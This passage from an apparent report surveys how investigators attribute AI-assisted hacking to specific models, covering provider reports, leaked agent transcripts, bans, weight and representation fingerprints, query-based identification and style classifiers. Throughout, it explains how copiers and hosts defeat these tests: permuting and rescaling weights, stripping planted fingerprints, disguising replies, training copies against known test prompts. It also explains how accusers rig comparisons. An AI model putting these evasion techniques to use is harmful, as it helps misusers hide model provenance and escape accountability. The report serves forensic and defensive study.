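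The published account describes the models in detail but gives little information about the hackers beyond their languages and apparent motives, and language is a weak guide to nationality. A group working in Spanish and English used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to compromise at least 15 organisations in an operation aimed at Argentine health care. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8. The others worked in Russian and Indonesian.

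Two more CrowdStrike cases involve ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents for testing network security. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) does not identify the operator, although researchers had found the attacker's saved Claude Code sessions in open folders. Three weeks later, CrowdStrike attributed a different ARTEX campaign, against more than 200 organisations, to a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. The group's control server had also exposed transcripts from its agents. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike nor the press report cited confirmation from a government or a victim. Anyone can download ARTEX, so its use in both campaigns is no reason to think the same people ran them.

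Files that hackers accidentally leave exposed can show every model they used, whereas a provider such as Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. When hackers stole 150 gigabytes of Mexican taxpayer and voter data around the turn of 2026, they used Claude and at times ChatGPT, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), so neither provider's logs would have covered the whole attack. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes how Cisco Talos researchers studied similar leaks, including prompt histories from Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and found that hackers mostly relied on closed models. But these samples come only from hackers who were careless with their files, and those who protect their servers may prefer quite different models.

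Even an unaltered transcript can show the wrong model, because hackers often buy access from middlemen. Anthropic found a criminal reseller that advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to another company's model. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, of forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. If so, an attacker's files could list a DeepSeek service when Claude produced the answers. The same uncertainty applies to the Chinese-speaking group CrowdStrike described, which reached Claude through a proxy service in China. Anthropic could determine from its logs what the group received, if it can distinguish the group's requests from those of the proxy's other customers.

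### Misleading names and a university prototype

Criminals also sell AI tools under invented names. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, appeared in 2023 and soon closed, but other sellers kept using the name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold as WormGPT and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Its researcher got the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions, which pointed to those models. This is reasonable evidence, though a seller can write anything in hidden instructions. xAI's records would have been better evidence for the Grok version.

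Only xAI could cut off the bot built on its model, because it hosts that model. The finding doesn't show in either case that the developer knew about the product or approved of it.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write malicious scripts as it ran. Investigators could easily identify the model because the program's code called it by name, but they were wrong about the program's purpose. Researchers at New York University recognised it as a prototype they had built for a study and uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, during testing. ESET then corrected its account.

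ESET's original mistake was modest. It had said that the sample looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, and it had not seen anyone use the code in an attack. But "AI-powered ransomware" suggests a criminal, and readers had no one else to suspect. A code sample can show what a program does and which model it calls, but it may not show why someone wrote it. Calling a few universities might not have helped either, since ESET had no particular reason to call the one the code came from.

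GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* describes how attackers disguise automated scanners that look for leaked passwords as those companies' web crawlers. A crawler identifies itself with a line of text that any program can copy, so a website owner who trusts that line would blame an AI developer for someone else's scan.

Investigators who have only the finished code may be able to tell that AI wrote it, but not which model. In May 2026 Google stopped a criminal group from using an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) lists signs that AI wrote the code, including tutorial-style explanatory comments, but doesn't name a model.

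### What happened to the hackers

In most of these cases, the known consequence was the loss of an account. A ban can interrupt an attack, and Anthropic uses what it learns to recognise similar activity later. But the penalty is tiny compared with the possible gains. One Russian-speaking extortionist in the September report sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from a single victim's data. If a replacement account cost $50 and Anthropic closed one every week, a year of bans would cost $2,600, and hackers who use stolen keys don't pay for the account at all.

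Some banned users do come back, though the evidence consists of individual cases. One person in Bangladesh, who was not a hacker but mass-produced fake political news, went through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and wrote that it expected further attempts. Among hackers, Miessler's list has a confirmed entry for ChatGPT use by the North Korean group Emerald Sleet in February 2024, when OpenAI closed the accounts involved. It has another a year later for North Korean hackers including Kimsuky, another name for Emerald Sleet. The individuals may have been different, but the first bans and publicity did not keep the group away.

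Microsoft went further with a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members used stolen customer keys to reach OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft and resold the access. People used the service to make, among other things, sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it publicly named four members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

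After the website seizure and the release of the court papers in January, members speculated online about who would be identified and published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Some wrote to those lawyers to blame one another. Losing trust in one's accomplices must make crime harder, but this reaction does not establish that being named deters hackers, because it began before Microsoft published any names. The seizure had also taken away a tool the group needed, so even a complete halt would not have shown that anyone was afraid of punishment. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to the police in several countries, and reported no arrests when it named the four.

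Police in Japan arrested three teenagers in early 2025 over unauthorised access to the phone company Rakuten Mobile, and later that year a 17-year-old over an attack on an internet café chain. The public evidence of AI use was thin, and Miessler's list grades it only as "suspected" in both cases. In the GTG-1002 case, the model is certain, but nobody outside Anthropic can say who was using it. Identifying the person matters much more for punishment than identifying the model. The teenagers also lived within reach of the police, unlike most of the operators in Anthropic's reports.

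### Switching to open-weight models

A ban works less well if the hacker has another model ready. Both of the more skilled groups in CrowdStrike's October report combined Claude with DeepSeek models, and the Chinese-speaking one had set up other AI tools as fallbacks. Vapor Panda ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Another Chinese-speaking hacker used DeepSeek for largely automated attacks after Western platforms had refused to help, according to the AI-written summary in OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). This is the clearest example of a hacker switching models, although refusals rather than bans seem to have caused the switch. DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so it may still have logs of what a hacker does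 after switching.

Hackers have many alternative models. According to Alger (2026), the security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", which together had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. The download count is weak evidence about crime, because one user or automated system can download a model many times and most people who want an unrestricted chatbot are presumably not hackers.

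Hackers still buy access to Claude through proxies and steal keys, which suggests that free, open-weight models are not perfect substitutes. If they were, stolen keys would have no resale value. According to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026), CrowdStrike also found that the main obstacle to running a larger AI-driven campaign was the budget for tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, rather than engineering skill. Revoking a stolen key can therefore hurt an attacker who doesn't fear the police, because it takes away computing power that somebody else was paying for.

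The attackers in CrowdStrike's October report nearly always used older models. Anthropic's September report likewise included no cases of hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Stronger safeguards on those models may have deterred hackers. But older models are also cheaper, and a company can report only the misuse it detects, so this pattern could have appeared without any deterrence.

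Nobody has measured whether identifying misusers deters them. Anthropic rated 33% of the hackers in its study of 832 accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and 56% in the second. The rise could mean that hackers became more dangerous, that minor offenders gave up, or that Anthropic got better at finding serious cases. Google was still reporting new AI use by Chinese and North Korean hackers in November 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*), but nobody knows how many such hackers there would have been without the earlier bans and reports.

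Providers could start by publishing how many banned users they later recognise under new accounts, and how long those users stay away. These figures would need careful interpretation, because Anthropic couldn't tell a hacker who had given up crime from one who had moved to an open-weight model, since neither would come back.

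## Tracing copied models by their weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, remove its refusals and publish it under a new name. Many of the "uncensored" models available to hackers are presumably altered copies of well-known ones. An examiner who has the weights of two models can test whether one was derived from the other. The best-known disputes over copying have been between developers, about credit and licences, but police could run the same tests on a model they find on a hacker's computer.

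### Three disputes over copying

On 29 May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a small model that could interpret images, and claimed that it outperformed GPT-4V and other leading systems. According to ECNS (2024), people soon noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, with some variables changed. This did not prove that the team had copied the weights, because the team could have used borrowed code to train its own. Both models' names also refer to Meta's Llama 3, so some of their weights could have matched because both started from that model.

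The most persuasive evidence was Llama3-V's ability to read characters from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. ModelBest's staff had spent months scanning and labelling these characters. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua, quoted in SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, said that this data had never been public and that Llama3-V made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Stolen training data might explain the ability, but two separately trained models would be unlikely to share their errors. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* adds that the differences between the two sets of weights looked like random noise with an average near zero. If the differences were also small, they would suggest that somebody had copied the weights and added a little noise.

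The students first conceded that their architecture was "very similar" (South China Morning Post, *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*). Two of them then apologised, said that a third team member had written the code, and announced that they would withdraw the model (TechNode, *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model*, 2024).

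The accusation against Huawei in 2025 had weaker support. An anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, based on a comparison of statistics of the models' attention weights, which help determine how strongly each word in a text influences the others. Huawei denied copying, and critics replied that unrelated models could match in the same way. This objection was serious because a few dozen summary figures, one for each layer, may well follow a similar trend in any two models of similar design. The accusers needed to show how rarely unrelated pairs match so closely.

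A model name linked Composer 2, a 2026 coding model from the company Cursor, to Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor then acknowledged the connection, which was much better evidence than the name. Outsiders could not have compared the two models' weights, because Cursor offered Composer 2 as a hosted model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track.

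### When a copier rearranges the weights

The simplest test lines up the two models' weights and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured 0.998 between Llama 2 7B and a version trained further on a little financial text. The similarity was 0.53 for a version that another developer had trained on 500 billion more tokens, mostly code.

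A copier can defeat this test without any training by reordering the model's internal units and moving the connected weights to match, which leaves the model working exactly as before. When Tang and colleagues did this throughout Llama 3.1 8B, its similarity to the original fell to 0.04.

Rescaling has a similar effect. An attention layer multiplies its input by a query matrix Q and a key matrix K. In a basic design, only the product QKᵀ (Q times K, with K's rows and columns swapped) affects how strongly one word influences another. A copier can therefore double a column of Q and halve the matching column of K without changing what the model does.

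Take a tiny layer with Q = [2 0; 1 2] and K = [1 1; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows. Then QKᵀ = [2 0; 3 2]. Suppose a copier

- multiplies the first column of Q by 4 and divides the first column of K by 4;
- halves the second column of Q and doubles the second column of K;
- swaps the two rows in both matrices, as part of renumbering the units.

The new matrices are Q′ = [4 1; 8 0] and K′ = [0 2; 0.25 2]. Every entry has changed, and the cosine similarity between Q and Q′ is only 0.59. But Q′K′ᵀ = [2 3; 0 2], which contains the same four numbers as before in different places.

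The singular values of a matrix measure how far it stretches space along perpendicular directions, and they stay the same when someone reorders its rows and columns. For a two-by-two matrix, their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, and their product is the absolute value of the determinant. Here the squared entries add up to 4 + 0 + 9 + 4 = 17 and the determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 3 = 4, so the singular values are 4 and 1 both before and after the changes. An examiner who compares them finds an exact match.

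Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) build a fingerprint on this principle in *SELF*. From each of a model's first eight layers, they take the 256 largest singular values of QKᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of QᵀK, which also survive both kinds of change. They scale each list to a standard length and add up the differences between two models. A total below 24 counts as a match. The standard chat version of Qwen2.5 7B is 0.6 from its base model, while a version with extensive further training on code is 21.0 away. In the same comparison, the closest unrelated model is 34.5 from its target. One heavily cut-down version of Llama 2 scores 23.3, just below the cutoff.

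The method detects only inherited weights. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama 2's weights and also learned from the outputs of two other models, OpenLlama2-7B and MPT-7B. The fingerprint linked it to Llama 2 but not to the other two. Zhang and colleagues accept that a negative result cannot rule out copying through outputs.

Zeng et al. (2026), in *AWM*, instead try to undo the rearrangement. They search for the best pairing between the two models' units and then compare the realigned weights, which takes under 30 seconds on one graphics card.

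Cisco has released a free tool that combines five measurements of the weights, including a direct comparison of the weights and the geometry of the numbers that represent each word fragment. The tool leaves the vocabulary out of its score because many developers train their own models with somebody else's vocabulary.

An examiner must also guard against a dishonest accuser. Some methods calculate the fingerprint as the models process a chosen text, so the accuser can search for a text that makes two unrelated models look alike. Zhang and colleagues did this with an earlier method, HuRef, and raised the measured similarity between Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5 7B from 28% to 95%. When they retrained a copy of Llama 2 to disguise it as a Qwen model, their own test still matched it to Llama 2, even after the retraining had ruined the copy's ability to predict text. A court could reduce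 the risk of a rigged comparison by having a neutral expert choose the texts, or by preferring a test that needs no text.

### Comparing the models' internal states

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. An examiner can give two models the same 200 sentences and record, for each model, which sentences produce similar representations. If both models group the sentences in the same way, their similarity score is high. Renumbering a model's units does not change the score.

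Tang and colleagues found a serious flaw in the usual similarity score: two unrelated sets of random numbers scored 0.976 out of 1 with 200 samples and 8,192 units. A standard correction reduced this to 0.001, but seven unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another. When the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54. Training on similar text therefore seems to make models internally similar, even without copying. The well-known REEF method, with its usual cut-off of 0.5, wrongly matched all 672 unrelated pairs in the researchers' main test.

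Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, look at refusals instead. They give a model harmful and harmless prompts, average its representations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction for each middle layer, and they combine these into a single direction to compare between models. Copies stored at lower numerical precision scored at least 0.97 against their base models, and blends with other models scored 0.67 to 0.79. Independently trained models scored close to zero.

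Modifying a copied model can lower its score on this fingerprint. The score fell to about 0.5 for versions altered to break their refusals, which is the change a misuser is most likely to want. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with many of its weights removed scored only about 0.3 against other versions of the same model. The fingerprint also compares models unit by unit. Separately trained models number their units in arbitrary order, which helps explain why they score near zero, so a copier could probably get the same low score by renumbering the units.

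Tang and colleagues' own method follows how a representation changes from one layer to the next, which they call a computational trajectory. For each sentence and layer they measure

- how large the layer's change is compared with the representation it started from;
- how much that figure differs from the previous layer's;
- how far the representation has moved in total since the first layer.

All three depend only on lengths, so renumbering doesn't change them. Two unrelated models may have similar representations, but they tend to reach them by different steps.

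The researchers also tested their method by training copies to avoid detection. The similarity score fell almost to −1, the lowest possible, when the attacker knew the test sentences, but stayed above the cut-off of 0.5 throughout when the sentences were secret. The method therefore depends on keeping the sentences secret, which would be awkward in court. A defendant's expert would want to repeat the test with the same sentences, and anyone who saw them could then train a copy to avoid detection.

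### How often the tests are right

Each method's developers reported the results below. Quantisation means storing weights at lower precision, pruning means removing some of them, and merging means combining the weights of several models. An adapter is a small set of added weights, and distillation trains one model to imitate another.

| Method | Models tested | Changes covered | Related models recognised | Unrelated models wrongly matched |
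|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values (Zhang and colleagues) | 65 models from seven base models | further training, pruning, quantisation, merging | 97.9% | 1%, fixed by the choice of cut-off |
| Realigned weights (Zeng et al.) | 150 pairs | six kinds of later training | 60 of 60 | 0 of 90 |
| Five weight signals (Cisco) | 111 pairs | further training, quantisation, distillation, new vocabularies | 52 of 55 | 1 of 56 |
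| Refusal direction (Xu and Sheng) | 76 versions of six base models | further training, adapters, quantisation, merging | all assigned to the right family | none among eight independent models |
| Trajectories (Tang and colleagues) | 56 models from seven families | further training, adapters, quantisation, merging, distillation | 98 of 98 pairs | 0 of 672 pairs |

Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, from which Cisco's counts of three missed relatives and one false match follow. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4. Such changes explain the missed relatives better than the false match.

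These scores probably overstate the methods' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the benchmark they report, although any value from 22 to 26 gave more than 99% accuracy. Tang and colleagues' 672 unrelated pairs all come from the same seven families, so they provide much less evidence than 672 independent pairs would. Even with 90 independent pairs, a test that wrongly matched 2% of unrelated models would have about a 16% chance of making no mistakes. An examiner who searches a database of hundreds of models needs an error rate far below 2%.

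Results also depend on how researchers run a test. Tang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.9996 when directly comparing the weights of Llama 2 7B and WizardMath, a version of Llama trained further on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues reprint a figure of 0.025 from an earlier paper for the same method and models. The first figure indicates an obvious copy and the second no relation, so a court should want to see the code as well as the score.

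In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on a model family with documented ancestry. NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models on Alibaba's Qwen weights, others on Meta's Llama weights and others on its own. Cisco's tool listed the 15 closest matches to each Nemotron model in a catalogue where 12.0% of the models were Qwen. On average, Qwen models made up 20.9% of the matches for the Qwen-based group, 11.9% for the group built on NVIDIA's own weights and none for the Llama-based group. The averages were in the right order, but individual models in each of the first two groups ranged from 7% to 33%, so the share of Qwen matches could not have revealed the ancestry of an individual disputed model.

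The other method, from the company VAIL, compares how models respond to fixed inputs. It found more Qwen matches than expected, even for the models NVIDIA had built on its own weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the resemblance, but the researchers could not tell whether the matches came from this or from differences between the catalogues and methods. They treat similarity as a reason to investigate, and require documents, checks of saved weights or an authoritative outside analysis before calling one model a descendant of another.

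### Naming several possible ancestors

Most tests look for a single best match, but a merged model has several parents, and a model may descend from another through intermediate versions. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a set of candidates instead.

The examiner gives the suspect model and every candidate the same prompts, and measures how far each candidate's responses are from the suspect's. To test whether the closest candidate stands out by more than chance would explain, a program shuffles the distances among the candidates for each prompt 1,000 times. If at most 5% of the shuffled results contain a candidate that stands out as much as the real one, the examiner moves the closest candidate from the pool to the set. The examiner repeats the test until no remaining candidate stands out.

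Given enough prompts, the set should include every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time. Qiu and colleagues checked this on 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When the 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. These experiments compared the models' outputs, but the procedure could also use internal representations, because it needs only a distance between models for each prompt.

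The 95% guarantee limits the chance of missing an ancestor to 5%. It does not put the same limit on the chance of including a model that is not an ancestor, which is what someone facing an accusation would care about. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this chance grows with the size of the pool. In a separate test of whether a model had any ancestor in the pool, their method's precision and recall were both above 97%. They also propose using the probability from the first round as evidence that a developer did not copy. But a high probability shows only that the test found no link to the models in the pool, which may not have included the real ancestor.

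### From an ancestor to a culprit

All the weight and representation tests require access to the suspect model's internals. Zhang and colleagues imagine a trusted examiner who gets temporary access to both models, which could work between two companies under a court order. The victim of a hack usually has only commands, files and messages, so investigators would have to seize the hacker's computer or find an exposed server with the weights on it.

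Weights can also contain clues to the type of chip used to create a model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes how researchers recovered traces of models' initial random values and matched them to the type of chip that generated them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies matched chips whose export to China the United States restricts. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the companies also trained the models on those chips. The method doesn't test whether one model descends from another, and Cisco warns that two models can start from the same random seed without either being a copy of the other.

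Suppose police find a modified Qwen model on a server that somebody used for extortion. A fingerprint of its weights may be strong evidence that Alibaba trained the original. But Alibaba may have had no contact with the person who removed the model's refusals of harmful requests, and that person may have had no contact with the extortionist.

An exact match with a published variant would be more useful, because the site that hosts it may have a record of which account uploaded it. That account could lead police to whoever modified the model. To identify the extortionist, they would still need to find out who rented the server, who logged in and where the money went.

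## Recognising a model from its text, code and replies

Investigators often never obtain the model's weights. They may have a scam chatbot that still answers questions, or only the emails and scripts left behind. An investigator who can question the suspect system can choose questions that distinguish between models, and ask more if the answers are unclear. An investigator who has only emails and scripts must work with whatever the model happened to write.

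### Questioning a suspect system

Asking a system what it is gives unreliable answers. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that named the wrong model or maker. Upstage's SOLAR identified itself as GPT-3, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models named DeepMind as its maker. This usually happens because a developer trained the model on text written by another developer's model. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

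Their tool, LLMmap, looks at how a system replies to a fixed set of questions:

1. The examiner sends eight queries. They include questions about who created the model and how large its training set is, a request for help building a bomb, and a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. Most models refuse the bomb request, but they word the refusal differently.
2. An existing language model turns each query and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content and wording.
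3. A small neural network condenses all eight exchanges into one list of 384 numbers, the system's signature.
4. The tool compares this signature with a stored collection and names the model with the closest one.

A simpler version doesn't use the collection and picks from a fixed list of 42 models. Each version has to work despite the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots, which can change a reply a great deal. Pasquini and colleagues therefore trained the network on simulated applications and tested it on others with different instructions.

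| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick the model from a fixed list of 42 | 95.3% |
| Find the closest signature, for models used to train the network | 91.1% |
| Find the closest signature, for models added to the collection later | 81.3% |
| Tell whether a model is in the collection at all | 82.3% |

The bottom row matters most when the suspect could be any model, listed or not. If the errors are spread evenly, the tool would misidentify nearly one in five unlisted models as a listed one.

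Altered copies are also difficult to recognise. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed still had a signature close to the original's, because most of its replies had not changed. A version trained further on medical data had a much less similar signature, and its replies now named OpenAI as its developer. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a rerun of LLMmap that ranked the possible parents of 22 suspect models. The tool ranked the right parent first for 5 models and in the top three for 11. Someone investigating a hacker's modified model would probably get results closer to these than to 95%.

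A deployer can make a model harder to identify through questioning by altering any reply that names a model or contains a refusal. Doing so cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. But Pasquini and colleagues also reached about 90% accuracy with 30 ordinary prompts, such as requests to recommend a film, which a deployer could hardly block without ruining the product.

An examiner can also identify the model behind an agent by watching how the agent handles a failed task. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) asked agents to copy awkward strings of characters exactly into a tool's input field. Models break text into pieces in different ways, so some garbled the string and the tool rejected it. The researchers then recorded the order in which each agent tried different repairs. They identified the right model out of six 96.0% of the time with 50 such tests, 92.8% with ten and 65.2% with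 one. Two sizes of Llama 3 break up text identically, so the repairs were essential for telling them apart.

Zhao and colleagues instructed the other five models to pose as GPT-4o. A conventional classifier based on writing style scored only 29.6% in this test, where guessing would score about 17%. It recognised GPT-4o itself 94% of the time, but the published scores imply that about two thirds of the agents it labelled GPT-4o were other models. An investigator relying on it would have blamed OpenAI for about 40% of the impostors.

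AgentTrace's results assume that the software around the model stays the same and that the examiner can see what the agent sends to its tools. Those conditions suit a company checking whether a supplier has swapped models, but they rarely hold for the victim of a break-in, who doesn't control the intruder's software.

### Secret answers planted in advance

Before releasing a model, a developer can choose a few secret prompts, often strings that no ordinary user would type, and train the model to give a fixed answer to each. A suspect system that gives the same answers very probably contains that model. Two well-known schemes are IF-SFT, which plants eight of these prompt-and-answer pairs, and Chain&Hash, which plants ten.

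*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead plants gaps in a model's knowledge. The researchers had GPT-4 write 500 ordinary questions, asked the model each one three times, and kept the 100 it answered most confidently. They then trained the model to stop giving those 100 answers while keeping the rest of its behaviour. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it the same 100 questions and counts either how often the original answer has become very improbable or how often the reply shares almost no wording with that answer.

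All 100 questions gave the expected result on the marked model. Marking slightly lowered the model's average score on 18 standard tests, from 0.640 to 0.631. The questions read much more naturally than the older schemes' prompts, so a dishonest host would find them harder to spot.

The weakness of this design is that an unmarked model can also fail to give an answer, for example because it never learned it. If the examiner can see only the replies, a model that refuses to answer or replies in another language would also seem to have the gap. Xu and colleagues chose their cut-offs so that unmarked models almost never counted as matches, but a court would want the same check on models with the suspect model's language and refusal patterns.

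Further training also fills the gaps. After 1,000 steps, 82–87% of the questions still worked, depending on the measure, but only 18–23% did after 20,000. Planted answers can disappear even faster. In tests on three models, *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) found that ordinary further training cut the success rate of two older schemes to between 0 and 0.4, while a watermark-based fingerprint survived intact.

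Fingerprints are less reliable when the host is trying to hide the model's origin. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten fingerprinting schemes as such a host might. Every fingerprint check failed for eight of them, including IF-SFT and Chain&Hash, and 94% and 65% of the checks failed for the other two. The models remained useful to customers. If a host had a reason to remove a fingerprint, its absence is therefore almost no evidence of innocence. A fingerprint that remains is still informative, and many people who misuse a downloaded model may never think to look for one.

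Planted fingerprints also depend on the developer's cooperation, since only the developer knows the secret prompts. Developers designed the fingerprints to prove ownership when commercial rivals copy their models, and may be much less eager to test a chatbot that somebody is using for fraud.

### Text, code and clicks left behind

In the best-known test on text alone, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*) collected 11,000 replies each from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

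Word choice did much to identify a model. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "overall", and Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". A classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words in every reply. Closely related models were much harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing.

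Program code gives the writer less freedom than prose, and the evidence that it can be traced to a particular model is weaker. An early approach assumed that a model would assign a higher probability to its own code than to other models' code. *The "code" of Ethics* (2023) tested this with a cut-off that wrongly attributed code to a model 5% of the time. For four of the models, the method identified only 12–26% of their code on average. For a fifth, CodeGen, it identified 72.1% of the Java but 6.3% of the JavaScript, so a result in one programming language may not carry over to another.

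*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) reports better results with a method called Anubis. It scored at least 0.9 in separating DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGemma and Stable-Code, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. But it needed about 2,000 samples of code from the same source, and the suspect model's estimates of how probable each sample was. An investigator with one malicious script has too few samples, and can get the estimates only if the suspect is an open-weight model that the investigator can run. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) found consistent differences between four models' code across four programming languages. But choosing among four models is far easier than identifying the model in the Google case, where investigators found signs that AI had written the attack code but could not name the model.

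An agent also leaves a record of its actions. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out 1,050 research and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, while a script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and the time between them. A classifier could usually identify the model from these records alone. Scores for individual models, which count both missed and wrong identifications, ranged from 45% to 96%, against about 7% for guessing. Timing was the most useful clue. The classifier did much worse when random delays were added, but it largely recovered after being retrained on delayed records.

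The classifier's score fell to near chance when the researchers connected the same models to the browser through different software. Training on records from both programs brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81 out of 1. An investigator therefore needs reference samples made with the intruder's own software. Somebody could prepare these in advance for a public tool like ARTEX by running many models through it, but not for software that a hacker wrote privately.

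*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 345,667 agent records from 21 public benchmarks and found stable differences between models, even after allowing for the task and the surrounding software. A more portable fingerprint therefore probably exists, but identifying the model behind a single intrusion is harder than finding average differences across many records.

### When the source may not be on the list

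Sun and colleagues' classifier always attributes a text to one of five models. If half of the texts an investigator receives come from those five and half from other models or people, the classifier would correctly attribute 97.1% of the texts from the five and none of the others, so only about 49% of its answers (0.5 × 0.971) would be correct.

Collecting more text reduces random error, but it does not correct the error caused by leaving the true source off the classifier's list of possible models. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and then showed the classifier Grok's replies, it labelled 82.8% of them ChatGPT. At that rate, someone with 100 messages from a scam run on Grok would see about 83 attributed to ChatGPT, which would look like overwhelming evidence for the wrong model.

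A classifier can try to recognise that a text or action record is unfamiliar. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving one agent at a time off the classifier's list. On the scale used for Anubis, most of the omitted agents scored above 0.6, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. But Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was on the list, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks when it was left off, meaning its records looked more familiar than those of agents on the list. The OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face would also have been missing from an outsider's list, and an outsider's classifier might well have attributed its actions to another company's model.

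People also edit what models write. Sun and colleagues could still identify the source more than 91% of the time after another model had paraphrased all the replies or translated them into Chinese, and 58% of the time after it had summarised them. But they trained a new classifier on text altered in the same way, whereas an investigator usually doesn't know whether anyone reworded a message, or with what tool. Some messages also have more than one source. If Claude drafts an email, DeepSeek shortens it and the sender corrects it, a classifier that can name only one model will give an incomplete answer.

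Frequent model updates make the reference samples outdated. The classifier learned Claude's style from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's from DeepSeek-V3, but hackers in 2026 were using Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company's style may change from one model to the next, so an investigator has to collect new samples after each release. If the provider has withdrawn a hosted model, it may be too late to collect samples from it.

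These tests are more useful when other evidence has already reduced the number of possible models. If investigators find evidence of accounts with only two providers on a suspect's computer, comparing the styles of the providers' models could help show which one wrote a message.

### Accusers who rig the test

A dishonest accuser can rig some comparisons of weights. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that an accuser can also rig tests that look only at a model's outputs. In the schemes they studied, the accuser presents a set of test inputs and argues that only a copy of its own model would respond to them in a particular way. A dishonest accuser can prepare inputs that many independently trained models respond to in that way. This worked against all five well-known schemes the researchers tried. They could also falsely claim ownership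 of the model behind Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service.

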